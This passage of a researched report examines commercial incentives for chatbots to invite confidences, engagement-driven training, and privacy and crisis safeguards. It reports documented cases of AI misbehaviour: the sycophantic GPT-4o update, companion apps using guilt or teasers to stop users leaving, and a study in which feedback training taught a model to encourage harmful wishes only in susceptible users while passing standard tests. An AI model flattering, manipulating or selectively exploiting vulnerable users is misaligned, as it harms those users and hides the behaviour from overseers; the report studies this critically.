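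Ten months of changes give Hitzig's prediction some support. OpenAI opened some conversations about medical, legal and financial advice to advertising, though its launch rules had seemed to exclude them. It also began to receive purchase data and let advertisers upload lists of people. PPC Land describes the new privacy policy as the kind of step Hitzig had warned about. But OpenAI still labels ads, still says it keeps chats from advertisers, and has spelled out protections for people who are lonely or grieving. The changes extend the advertising business a long way without plainly breaking any of the January principles, although a company can keep to its principles and still move far from what users expected.

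Altman's own position on advertising has moved further. In 2024 he called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern. Internal documents later projected that OpenAI would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026.

### What works against the incentive

Business customers give developers a reason to build something other than a confidant. A hospital that buys accounts for its pharmacists wants accurate work, and would probably be alarmed if the chatbot asked one of them about her marriage. OpenAI says its business and subscription sales are already strong. In August, advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, equal to a twentieth of the $20 billion in total revenue that *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives for 2025. But a consumer team can still pursue its own targets, whatever the company earns from businesses. PPC Land reports an internal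 target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026, well above the August rate, so there is pressure to increase advertising revenue.

Computing costs are a stronger restraint, at least for now. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's computing costs for 2025 at more than $9 billion. Free users who turn off ads get fewer messages and lose some features, which suggests that OpenAI regards a long conversation without ads as an expense. This restraint weakens as computing gets cheaper. If a message in the invented example cost half a cent instead of 1 cent, a fall in churn from 10% to 9.2% would be enough to offset the cost of a subscriber doubling their messages.

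Losing users' trust could also be costly, especially when a rival advertises the difference. OpenAI reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. It did not explain the metrics, and the test was then only six weeks old and confined to the United States. The need for trust gives a company that wants confidences good reason to keep them safe, but not much reason to stop inviting them. People would leave a chatbot that leaked their secrets, but they may like one that gets them to tell more. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, people trusted the sympathetic chatbots built to collect personal information as much as the harmless ones.

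Lawsuits can make a few conversations extremely expensive. If a company lost $10 million over one user's death, the loss would equal the entire value of about 59,000 subscribers at the hypothetical $170 each. The suits against OpenAI over suicide and psychosis give it a reason to handle such conversations carefully, and perhaps to cut some short. They give it much less reason to worry about Ines's marriage, because a conversation that leads someone to reveal more than they meant to seldom causes an injury that a court can value in money.

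The argument that developers earn more when users confide is most convincing for a chatbot that can use confidences to sell ads elsewhere, and for a companion app whose subscribers would leave if they stopped feeling close to it. It is weaker for a general subscription, where more conversation raises the developer's costs but adds no revenue unless it keeps people from cancelling. In every case the link between intimacy and revenue is an inference. OpenAI's public advertising figures cover revenue, advertisers and countries, but don't separate users who confide from those who don't, and neither do the public data cited for the other companies. A developer could test the link by having its chatbot ask a random half of consenting users one more question about their feelings, then comparing how many users in each half remained after six months and how much revenue they had brought in.

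## Whether training rewards chatbots that invite confidences

A chatbot can learn to encourage confidences without anyone at the company asking for it. Developers improve chatbots by trying many slightly different replies or versions and keeping those that score well. If the score depends on whether users like a reply or come back later, and personal questions raise it, this process favors asking them.

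There is good evidence that training can reward engagement, meaning measured use such as messages sent or return visits. There is much less evidence that models selected this way behave more intimately. No public evidence shows that a developer has rewarded disclosure itself, for instance by scoring replies on how much users reveal in response.

### How a personal question could win

After a language model has learned from text, developers train it further to behave as an assistant, partly with people's ratings. A developer can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a user would rate a reply. In the next step, a form of reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. If people tend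 to click thumbs up when a chatbot asks how they are feeling, the reward model will learn that pattern and the chatbot will ask more often, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

Before releasing a new version, a company may also run an A/B test, which gives each of two random groups of users a different version and compares what they do. Ratings capture people's immediate reactions to a reply, but an A/B test can also measure whether they come back.

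In this invented example, Ines is one of 20,000 people who ask a chatbot how to report a mistake at work. The company gives half of them version A, which explains the procedure, and the other half version B, which explains it equally well and adds, "How have you been since it happened?" Within a week, 40% of version A's users return, compared with 44% of version B's. With groups this large, chance would rarely produce a gap of even two points. A company that chooses its releases by return visits will choose version B, although a comparison of the explanations alone would have found no difference.

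The test doesn't show why version B won. Some people may have come back because talking helped, and others because they felt rude leaving a question unanswered. The overall return rate also doesn't show which users came back more often. If a fifth of users are lonely, and the question raises their return rate from 60% to 80% while everyone else's stays at 35%, the overall rate rises from 40% to 44%. The whole gain then comes from lonely people, even though nobody at the company set out to target them.

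The next candidate is now compared with version B, and it might ask two questions. This process stops when adding another question no longer brings more people back, which may be long after the questions have stopped helping them.

Real A/B tests might favour warmth rather than questions, since only warmth was associated with a shift towards AI in Shi and colleagues' analysis. They also shape a model slowly, because each test yields one decision about one version, while a reward model can judge millions of replies. Short tests can also mislead a company. If Kirk and colleagues' trial had lasted only a week, it would have recorded how much people liked emotional conversations but missed most of the growth in their reliance on the AI.

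### Companies that have trained on engagement

Chai, a companion app, published an early example in 2023. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used GPT-J, a small open model that they had trained further on novels and other literature. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies and a reward model chose which one to send. The researchers trained the reward models on records of Chai's own users, to predict whether a user would keep talking, whether the user would accept a reply without pressing the button for a different one, or both. They didn't retrain the chatbot itself. Choosing among its replies was enough to produce these gains over the same chatbot without a reward model:

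| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Conversation length and retention seem less closely connected in the paper's table than in its abstract, which reports conversations up to 70% longer and says that this translates into over 30% more retention. In the table, the reward model that prolonged conversations the most did the least to bring people back a month later. A company that tracks return visits could therefore end up with a different chatbot from one that tracks time spent.

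Reward models trained on users' star ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%. The replies people rate highly may therefore not be the ones that keep them talking, although Chai asked for ratings on only 5% of replies and so had less of this data to learn from. Engagement can also change for reasons unrelated to what a chatbot says, since adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retries, ratings and retention, but not how personal the winning replies were or how much users disclosed.

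Meta has since done something similar on a far larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, starting from Llama 3.1. The developers used reward models to estimate engagement, then trained the chatbots with reinforcement learning. In week-long A/B tests between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new models increased engagement over the baseline, by up to 8.8% in "breadth" and 19.4% in "depth". Both measure use of the product, not disclosure. The models' rate of following instructions also rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, so people may have talked to the characters more just because the characters did what users asked.

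A reward model can also learn from the "love" reactions users give replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), these reactions correlated with long-term retention, and a reward model's predictions for ten past updates closely matched how often users then gave "love" reactions (r = 0.95). The paper warns that on its own this reward model would mainly favour a positive tone, and recommends separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. This matters for intimacy because a warm tone seems to be one of the things that make people comfortable confiding.

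### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists user ratings among the likely causes. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' saved memories worsened the problem in some cases, though the company had no evidence that they did so in general.

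OpenAI made its release decision much as the company in the invented case did. The small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it, and automated evaluations looked good, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

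Employees told The New York Times that return visits also counted in favour of the update. Users were more likely to come back daily to a candidate version that staff called HH, according to the newspaper's report, which Khaleej Times reprinted as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

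This is the closest documented case to a general-purpose chatbot gaining users by becoming more familiar with them. But the evidence comes from employees' accounts, without published measurements, and a chatbot can flatter people without inviting confidences. For example, it could tell Ines that she is a wonderful pharmacist without ever asking her anything.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that GPT-4o owed much of its appeal to this kind of training. In the passage ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, people involved describe training on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these comparisons hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But another part of the report, reposted by Low (2025), says the approach substantially increased the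 number of daily users. People seem to have returned more for the model's manner than for better answers, although the Journal's sources don't separate warmth from other things users might have liked, such as clearer formatting.

OpenAI later moved partway in the other direction. When it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day, according to Fortune (2026). Some of them complained that its replacement, GPT-5.2, had guardrails that discouraged the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o.

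### A model that learned whom to manipulate

None of these companies has published an experiment that isolates what users' approval does to a model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran one with simulated users. They took a small version of Llama 3 that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on ratings of its replies from language models playing the users. In one set of conversations, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. The model began encouraging them within a few rounds of training.

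Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so the researchers then made only some users susceptible. The background information for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else sound advice.

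Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out problematic conversations, helped prevent this in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A company that sampled a few hundred ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem too.

The model identified susceptible users from information about their character and past. Real users would reveal much of that information by confiding in the chatbot. If Ines told a chatbot it was the only one she could talk to, she would give it the sort of cue that Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit.

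The researchers decided how the susceptible users in the experiment would rate harmful replies, so the results show how training on such ratings affects a chatbot, but not how many people give them. Companies also combine ratings with other reward signals, and OpenAI's account suggests that these can limit the effect of ratings until someone changes how the signals are weighted.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

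A company whose companion app earns more when people stay has a reason to make leaving awkward. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user on six apps, exchange four messages with each chatbot and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and checked whether the chatbot's reply used guilt, neediness, a teaser or some other emotional pressure to keep the user there.

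| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five. Flourish, the wellbeing app whose trial found lasting benefits, is a public benefit corporation and didn't sell premium extras at the time.

The researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot simply said goodbye back, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent 3.60. The paper's claim that such replies increase engagement by up to 14 times comes from this comparison, and it sounds more dramatic than it is because hardly anyone kept talking after a plain farewell. The time people stayed after saying goodbye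 rose from 16 seconds to 98.

Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, kept people in the conversation. Among the people who answered a manipulative message and whose conversations the researchers coded, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

Trying to stop people from leaving a chat could drive a company's customers away. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange with a fictional app. Their intention to stop using it averaged 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 43 after the teaser, and 74 after a message in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. The teaser, which kept people longest, was therefore one of the least risky replies for the company, and a developer that selected for engagement while watching for cancellations would probably keep it.

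These experiments didn't measure whether anyone came back the next day or confided more. The audit also can't show what caused the apps' behaviour. It might have come from training on engagement, but it might also have come from a company's written instructions or the personality of a particular character, since some of these apps let users create characters. Chai fits poorly with the simplest explanation, that training on engagement caused the behaviour. It had published a method for selecting replies that keep people talking, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them.

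### How readily models accept intimacy

Researchers can test released models for intimate behaviour without seeing how the models were trained. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 messages that invite companionship, such as one telling the chatbot that only it truly understands the user. The messages are based on 31 kinds of behaviour found in Reddit posts about emotional experiences with AI. A language model graded each chatbot reply for traits that reinforce companionship and traits that maintain boundaries. Reinforcing traits include claiming human feelings, agreeing too readily, trying to keep the user talking and presenting AI as better than people. Boundary-maintaining traits include referring the user to other people or to professionals, mentioning the limits of software and declining a human role.

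All four models in the original study reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in between. Claude was the most likely to resist when users treated it as a person. But when users disclosed loneliness, grief or other troubles, Claude maintained boundaries as rarely as Gemma, and o3-mini maintained them more often. Presenting AI as better than human company was the least common reinforcing trait.

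INTIMA counts follow-up questions that go beyond what the user needs as a way of retaining the user, so version B's question about Ines would probably score as reinforcing companionship, though a caring nurse might ask the same thing. The scores describe a style of reply and don't separate harmful intimacy from welcome kindness. Kaffee and colleagues also attribute the behaviour to the ordinary training that teaches models to follow instructions, which need not involve engagement.

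INTIMA's published results are for models from 2025, though Kwok and colleagues have since applied its criteria to longer conversations. Two newer tests cover later models. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play people who grow steadily more attached to a chatbot over up to 12 turns, and scored the chatbot's replies from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment). In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, and close rewrites of them, to check whether replies broke rules against, for example, claiming emotions, flattering the user, replacing human relationships or using hooks to prolong a conversation.

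| Company | Average reinforcement score, Singh and colleagues | Share of checks failed, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.14 (Haiku 4.5), 0.26 (Sonnet 4.6) | 28.6% (Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 0.39 (GPT-5-nano), 0.40 (GPT-5) | 19.2% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Google | 0.80 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 0.82 (Gemini 3 Flash) | about 34% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 0.82 (Grok 4.1 Fast), 0.99 (an earlier fast Grok) | 13.8% (Grok 4.7) |

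The models in the middle column were available free in April 2026, and those on the right came out that September. The columns measure different things, but the EUDAIMONIA results by themselves show how fast a company's models can change. Grok 3 failed 67.3% of EUDAIMONIA's checks, the most of any model, and Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, failed the fewest. These failure rates are higher than they would be in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues kept only messages that had already led at least one older model to break a rule. In a separate set of longer conversations, Grok 4.7 failed 20.1% of checks and GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0%.

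Singh and colleagues argue that post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, shapes this behaviour more than size does, because large and small models from the same company scored similarly. Their ranking of the models is fairly reliable, but the size of the gaps depends on which model judges the conversations. A Claude model played the users and was also the main judge. When GPT-5.2 judged the same conversations, the highest average score was 2.4 times the lowest, compared with 7.1 times under the Claude judge.

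Post-training is a plausible explanation, and the improvement in Grok suggests that developers can reduce intimate behaviour. Neither test can show what increased it, because a company might train a warm model to attract users, to comfort them, or without having thought about it. None of the studies above ran a direct test, which would train one copy of a model for return visits and another for the quality of its answers, then compare how personal the two became.

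### What developers say and what outsiders can check

*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which OpenAI published before it sold ads, says the company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about how much time they spend. But it also says OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Version B would pass that test. Ines's return would be a sign of usefulness if she came back because the chatbot had helped her report the error, but the figure would look the same if she came back because she felt lonely without it.

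The company also seems to have set targets for return visits. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition two months after that post, and the company aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Engineers could meet such a target without making the model more intimate, for example with faster replies or better search. But The Decoder also reports a concern that the new GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users emotionally.

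Outsiders can compare a model's replies with OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, which set out how the companies want their models to behave. But these documents don't show how much weight each reward signal carries in training, and they don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. The Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and block a launch over a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. Outsiders can test the models OpenAI releases, but can't see whether it has ever held one back over its behaviour.

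Rewarding disclosure itself would be technically easy. Language models can already grade how intimate a message is, as several of the experiments above required, and a developer could use those grades as a reward signal. The chatbots known to have been built to draw people out were research projects, and Zhan and colleagues made theirs with hidden instructions rather than training. If personal replies already brought people back, a company would have little need to reward disclosure directly, because a reward for return visits would favour those replies anyway. Both kinds of training could produce the same chatbot, so an outsider would need the developer's records of what it rewarded to tell which had been used.

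## Design choices that protect people who confide

Designers can use a two-part test to decide whether a chatbot should ask a personal question or make a remark that invites a personal answer. Does the question or remark help with what the user asked for? Would the user still welcome it if they knew where the answer would go, whether into the chatbot's memory, a training set or a system that selects advertisements?

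Suppose a woman describes pain when she urinates and asks whether she needs a doctor, and the chatbot asks if she has a new sexual partner. The question helps it advise her, because the answer changes which infections are likely. She would probably accept the question if the chatbot used her answer only for this advice, but object if it saved the answer in a profile on a tablet she shares with her husband. The designer should therefore have the chatbot ask the question, explain why it matters, let her skip it, and not store the answer.

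Suppose a man asks how to halve a lasagne recipe, and the chatbot gives the quantities and asks whether he often feels lonely. His answer couldn't change the quantities, so the question fails the first part of the test. But if he had written that he was cooking for one since his wife died, he would have raised the subject himself, and ignoring it would be unkind.

A companion app that greets a user with "I've missed you" after four days away is a harder case. The user came for company, so the greeting arguably gives them what they asked for. But a language model doesn't process a conversation between messages, so nothing resembling missing someone happened in those four days. A user who enjoys the fiction may not mind. Someone who stayed away because they were seeing friends might feel guilty, and would probably resent the greeting if they learned that the app sent it to everyone whose visits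 had dropped. "Good to hear from you, how was the interview?" would be friendly without claiming that the app had missed them.

The test can be too strict, because people often want more than they ask for. Ines can report a dosing error without being asked how she has been, but she might be glad to be asked. The chatbot could offer to talk about that too, and let her decide.

### Fewer personal questions and claims of feeling

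Developers can write the test into a chatbot's instructions, penalise replies that fail it during training, or have a second model check replies before the chatbot sends them. Limiting the chatbot's questions should also reduce unnecessary disclosure, since Zhan and colleagues' chatbots collected much more personal information when they asked for it than when they just talked.

Such a limit would affect many ChatGPT conversations. Karnam and colleagues looked for replies that ended with a follow-up, meaning a further question or a request for more information. Before GPT-4o, participants went along with at least one follow-up in about 11% of conversations, and the share later rose to almost 50%. Personal data appeared in about 60% of these conversations, compared with about 40% of those in which participants ignored every follow-up. But longer conversations give people more chances both to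 go along with a follow-up and to mention something personal, so the follow-ups may not have caused the difference.

A badly timed question can also hurt. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, quotes someone who complained that when they told a chatbot their wife was cheating, it asked for their name.

Claims of feeling are common too. In Karnam and colleagues' data, 47% of ChatGPT's messages contained human-like language, and over a third of those expressed an inner state, such as being glad. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that went much further, saying they needed the user, calling the relationship irreplaceable and presenting their love as conditional on the user's investment. Some users came to feel responsible for their companion's emotional wellbeing. When one user's parents disapproved of a concert, her companion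 suggested that they might not understand how precious it was to her.

A developer could bar a chatbot from telling users that it needs them, or from setting them against their families, without making it unfriendly. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmer models made people only slightly more comfortable disclosing, so a modest reduction in warmth would probably not stop many people from confiding.

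Limiting a companion's affection would mainly harm people who already depend on it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* found that changes in a companion's behaviour could distress users accustomed to it, as happened to some GPT-4o users when OpenAI retired that model. People who have nowhere else to confide might stop confiding or move to an app with fewer safeguards. Developers could reduce this harm by applying the strictest limits to new characters and warning existing users before changing old ones.

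Limits like these rely on companies to restrain themselves. If personal questions bring people back, a company loses money by enforcing the limits, and a team with a target for daily users has a reason to interpret "serves the request" broadly. Publishing test results would make such lapses easier to notice, and benchmarks such as INTIMA already measure some of the same behaviour.

### Notices at the moment of disclosure

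A chatbot's interface can warn users before they send personal information. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested this in a study published in March 2026. They built a copy of ChatGPT's interface with a panel that opened when someone tried to send a name, email address, phone number, physical address, date of birth or social security number. The panel offered to remove each item, replace it with a fake one or make it less specific. It also linked to the settings for memory and training and answered common questions about privacy. Users could ignore it and send the message unchanged.

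Ten computer science students at one American university used the chatbot to summarise documents, search contracts and draft emails in two sessions a few days apart, first without the panel and then with it. The researchers supplied the documents and did not say that the study was about privacy. In the first session, eight of the ten showed no sign of considering privacy and disclosed most of the sensitive details. In the second, participants withheld or disguised most of them. At least a week later, all ten described disguising individual details as a way to protect privacy, compared with three before the study.

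The panel probably caused much of the change, but the study can't show how much, because everyone used it second. The students also worked with other people's details while a researcher recorded their screens.

The bigger limitation for confidences is that the panel detects details such as names and numbers. One participant said she had told ChatGPT about fears she would find hard to share even with a close friend. The panel would have missed those fears. It would also miss Ines's "I got a dose wrong in March and nobody noticed," which contains no name or number but could get her fired.

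Dash and colleagues' Attribution Shield comes closer. It predicts what a chatbot's memory might infer from a message, warns the user and suggests different wording. In tests, over 94% of the reworded messages prevented the sensitive inference while keeping the user's intent. The tool is less useful to someone who wants to talk about their diabetes than to someone who wants a diet plan and would rather not mention it.

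People may ignore notices. In a study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, only two of the ten participants opened the answers about privacy, and only one read any of them. Two participants found the repeated interruptions tedious at times.

Notices and privacy settings may also reassure people into disclosing more. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 American adults who use chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant imagined a chatbot with one privacy control at a time, for four of nine controls, and rated how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel and how helpful they would expect the chatbot to be. The table gives odds ratios for six of the controls. A ratio of 0.25 means the odds of a higher rating were a quarter of those for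 a button that deletes a conversation.

| Control | Willingness | Feeling protected | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anonymous chat | 0.71† | 0.62 | 0.81† |
| Extra login step | 0.40 | 1.05† | 0.57 |
| Memory on/off switch | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93† |
| Training opt-out | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Processing on the user's device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

† No statistically significant difference from deletion.

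The ratios compare each control with deletion, not with having no control, so a training opt-out may still have made people more willing than no control would. But the ranking is a poor guide to actual protection. People felt safest with a delete button, which may leave behind flagged copies and memories drawn from the chat, and less safe with on-device processing, which could keep a confidence from ever reaching the company. Some misunderstood on-device processing, including one person who thought it meant continuing the conversation on another device. Kwesi and colleagues sensibly suggest describing the result instead, for example saying that conversations never leave the device.

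A third of participants said that privacy controls would let them be more open or honest. About as many doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 40 people said both. More openness is a benefit if the protection is real, but a notice that only makes people feel safe exposes them further and gives the company more data. Notices alone therefore don't weaken the company's incentive to collect it.

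### Memory that asks first

A chatbot with memory off by default would carry nothing into later conversations until the user turned memory on. A less drastic option is to ask before saving each item. Zaman and Hoque propose a weaker protection, a short chat message telling the user what the system has saved, for instance that they have hypertension, with buttons to undo or edit. The memory would stay if the user missed the message. When they tried ChatGPT themselves, its existing "memory updated" notice did not always appear.

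They also recommend letting users allow some kinds of memory and block others. A user could let a chatbot remember their code formatting preferences but not their health, finances or location. One memory in the study's data, altered to protect the user, recorded treatment for opioid addiction.

People who confide in a chatbot without memory lose continuity between conversations. In Kwesi and colleagues' survey, 114 participants valued continuity, and one compared using a chatbot without memory to having a first therapy session every time. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of its automatic memory system, argues that saved notes go out of date. A chatbot might keep recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user has flown home. Notes can also contradict each other. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* includes an example from OpenAI in which one note records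 that the user is training for a marathon and another records a sprained ankle.

Automatic memory continually revises its picture of the user, which makes it hard to ask users about one item at a time. Users can correct a summary and say which subjects ChatGPT should bring up, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may not show everything ChatGPT remembers, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. Thurrott adds that turning the new system off brings back the older saved memories. That older system stored more than nine in ten memories without users asking it to.

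A reasonable compromise would be for the chatbot to remember ordinary preferences automatically but ask before saving anything about health, relationships, money or feelings. It could ask once, at the end of the conversation, to avoid interrupting a painful story. It should also word the question carefully, because "Save that you are hiding money from your husband?" would reveal the secret to anyone who saw the screen.

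These controls weaken the developer's incentive somewhat, because Ines has less reason to stay with a chatbot that forgets what she said about her marriage. Letting her take the chatbot's memories of her to a competitor would also weaken it, without making her start again.

### Keeping confidences out of advertising and training

Separating personal conversations from the rest of the business would weaken the incentive more. OpenAI already keeps ads out of some sensitive chats, but full separation would also stop those chats from influencing later ads or being used for training.

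One way to protect people who confide is to keep conversations about personal subjects separate from other chats. Kwesi and colleagues point to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 with plans for isolated health conversations and separate memories. This helps people who know in advance that they will discuss their health, but many confidences come up in chats about something else, as when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet and then explains that it is for a divorce. Software could move such a chat automatically, but it would have to read and classify the conversation first, and would sometimes misclassify it.

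A simpler rule would exclude every conversation from ad personalisation and training unless the user opted in. The company would lose advertising income, which might lead it to set tighter usage limits for people who can't pay. It would also lose conversations with distressed users that could help train a model to respond better, although volunteers could supply some.

Separation would work better on a chatbot funded by ads than on a subscription service, whose main reason to encourage confiding is to prevent cancellations.

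### Chats that the company cannot read

All of these measures depend on the company keeping its word, but technical designs can reduce that dependence. The simplest is to run the model on the user's phone or computer, so that the message never reaches a server. Zaman and Hoque recommend this for health apps, and suggest that larger services could use a small program on the device to mask identifying details or mark a message "do not store". However, models small enough for a phone are generally less capable, which matters if someone is describing symptoms.

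Ordinary encryption can't by itself hide a chat from the company, because a model on the company's server has to read the message to answer it. Confidential computing gets around this with a trusted execution environment, a part of the server that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the company's staff. Before sending a message, the user's device checks a digital fingerprint of the software inside.

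According to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026), Meta announced the largest such product, Incognito Chat for WhatsApp, on 13 May 2026 and said that it would not save conversations and that messages would disappear by default. Incognito Chat uses a system that Meta described in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). A smaller service, Confer, comes from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal. It encrypts conversations with a key stored on the user's device, and experts can check its code, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*. heise online's *Confer* contrasts it with the usual services, whose providers can read chats if necessary.

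The seal protects users only if the device's check is reliable. After auditing WhatsApp's system, the security firm Trail of Bits advised developers in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) to include all critical data in the fingerprint and trust nothing outside it. Otherwise a device could approve an altered system. Few users can judge this themselves, so most would be trusting the auditors instead of the company.

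The technology also doesn't protect people from someone who picks up their phone. Many participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study worried about relatives, and one mentioned a "snoopy spouse". An extra login step would help, but another participant observed that logging in can take a lot of energy when you are depressed. Disappearing messages may suit Ines better, and they would also leave less for her husband's lawyers to demand from the company.

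Sealed chats change the incentive more than any of the other measures. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reports that Meta's engineers, logging systems and commercial pipelines have no access to what people write in this mode. Meta therefore can't use those messages to choose ads, even if its policy changes. But people have to choose the mode, and Meta can still use ordinary conversations with its chatbot for advertising. Meta also benefits if the promise of privacy keeps people on WhatsApp.

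### Confidentiality and crisis detection

A chat that nobody at the company can read is hidden from advertisers, but also from anyone who might help. If a user plans suicide or describes hurting a child in such a chat, no staff member can review it or alert the authorities. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI system when even its maker can't see what users asked. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* describes the company's position as "cannot read, cannot moderate", and raises the possibility that a provider that doesn't know what users say will also escape liability.

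A confidential system can still offer some kinds of help. Automated moderation continues inside the sealed environment, so the software could recognise signs of danger and respond by showing a crisis line's number or offering to help the user write to a friend. If the user had agreed beforehand, it could also contact someone they had chosen.

Sealing chats would make it harder for a company to learn from its mistakes. OpenAI can look for weaknesses in its safeguards, and estimate how many users are at risk, because it can examine chats. Without that access, a company would have to rely on simulated users, volunteers, or totals that the system releases without the underlying text. If the chats are also deleted, the software can't connect a remark on Tuesday with one from the week before.

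But monitoring can discourage people from confiding. One of Kwesi and colleagues' participants feared that being too honest about mental health could lead to a police visit. A company can't detect a suicidal thought that someone never types, and a person who would confide only in a sealed chat might at least see a crisis line there. The right balance depends on two unknown figures: how many people would confide only if nobody could intervene, and how many people an intervention would save.

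Until there are better estimates, it seems sensible to let adults choose sealed chats that still run crisis detection, and to explain in ordinary chats who may read a message and when they would act on it. Abuse is harder to address because the person in danger may not be the one typing. If a parent confesses to abusing a child, showing the parent a crisis line does little to protect the child.

### Break reminders and referral to people

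Some laws now require break reminders, which appear after a set time and suggest that the user stop for a while. The usual trigger, a long session, may be the wrong one. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI with others who did not. The groups differed in how often they used chatbots and how much their use had grown, but not significantly in session length.

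If Ines opened a chatbot for ten minutes twelve times a day, she would never see a reminder that appears after an hour of continuous use, while someone editing a long report would see several. A reminder based on a rise in visits would fit the young adults' answers better, though the company would have to keep a record of those visits. The reminder should also wait until people finish what they are saying, because interrupting someone who is describing an assault would be worse than showing no reminder.

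Referral means encouraging the user to take a problem to someone who can do more about it. A generic suggestion to talk to friends can be cruel to someone who has none. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* was already sad about venting to an AI because they had no friends. A specific offer is more useful. The chatbot could help Ines draft a note to the supervisor who can change the dosing procedure, or find a confidential helpline for health workers.

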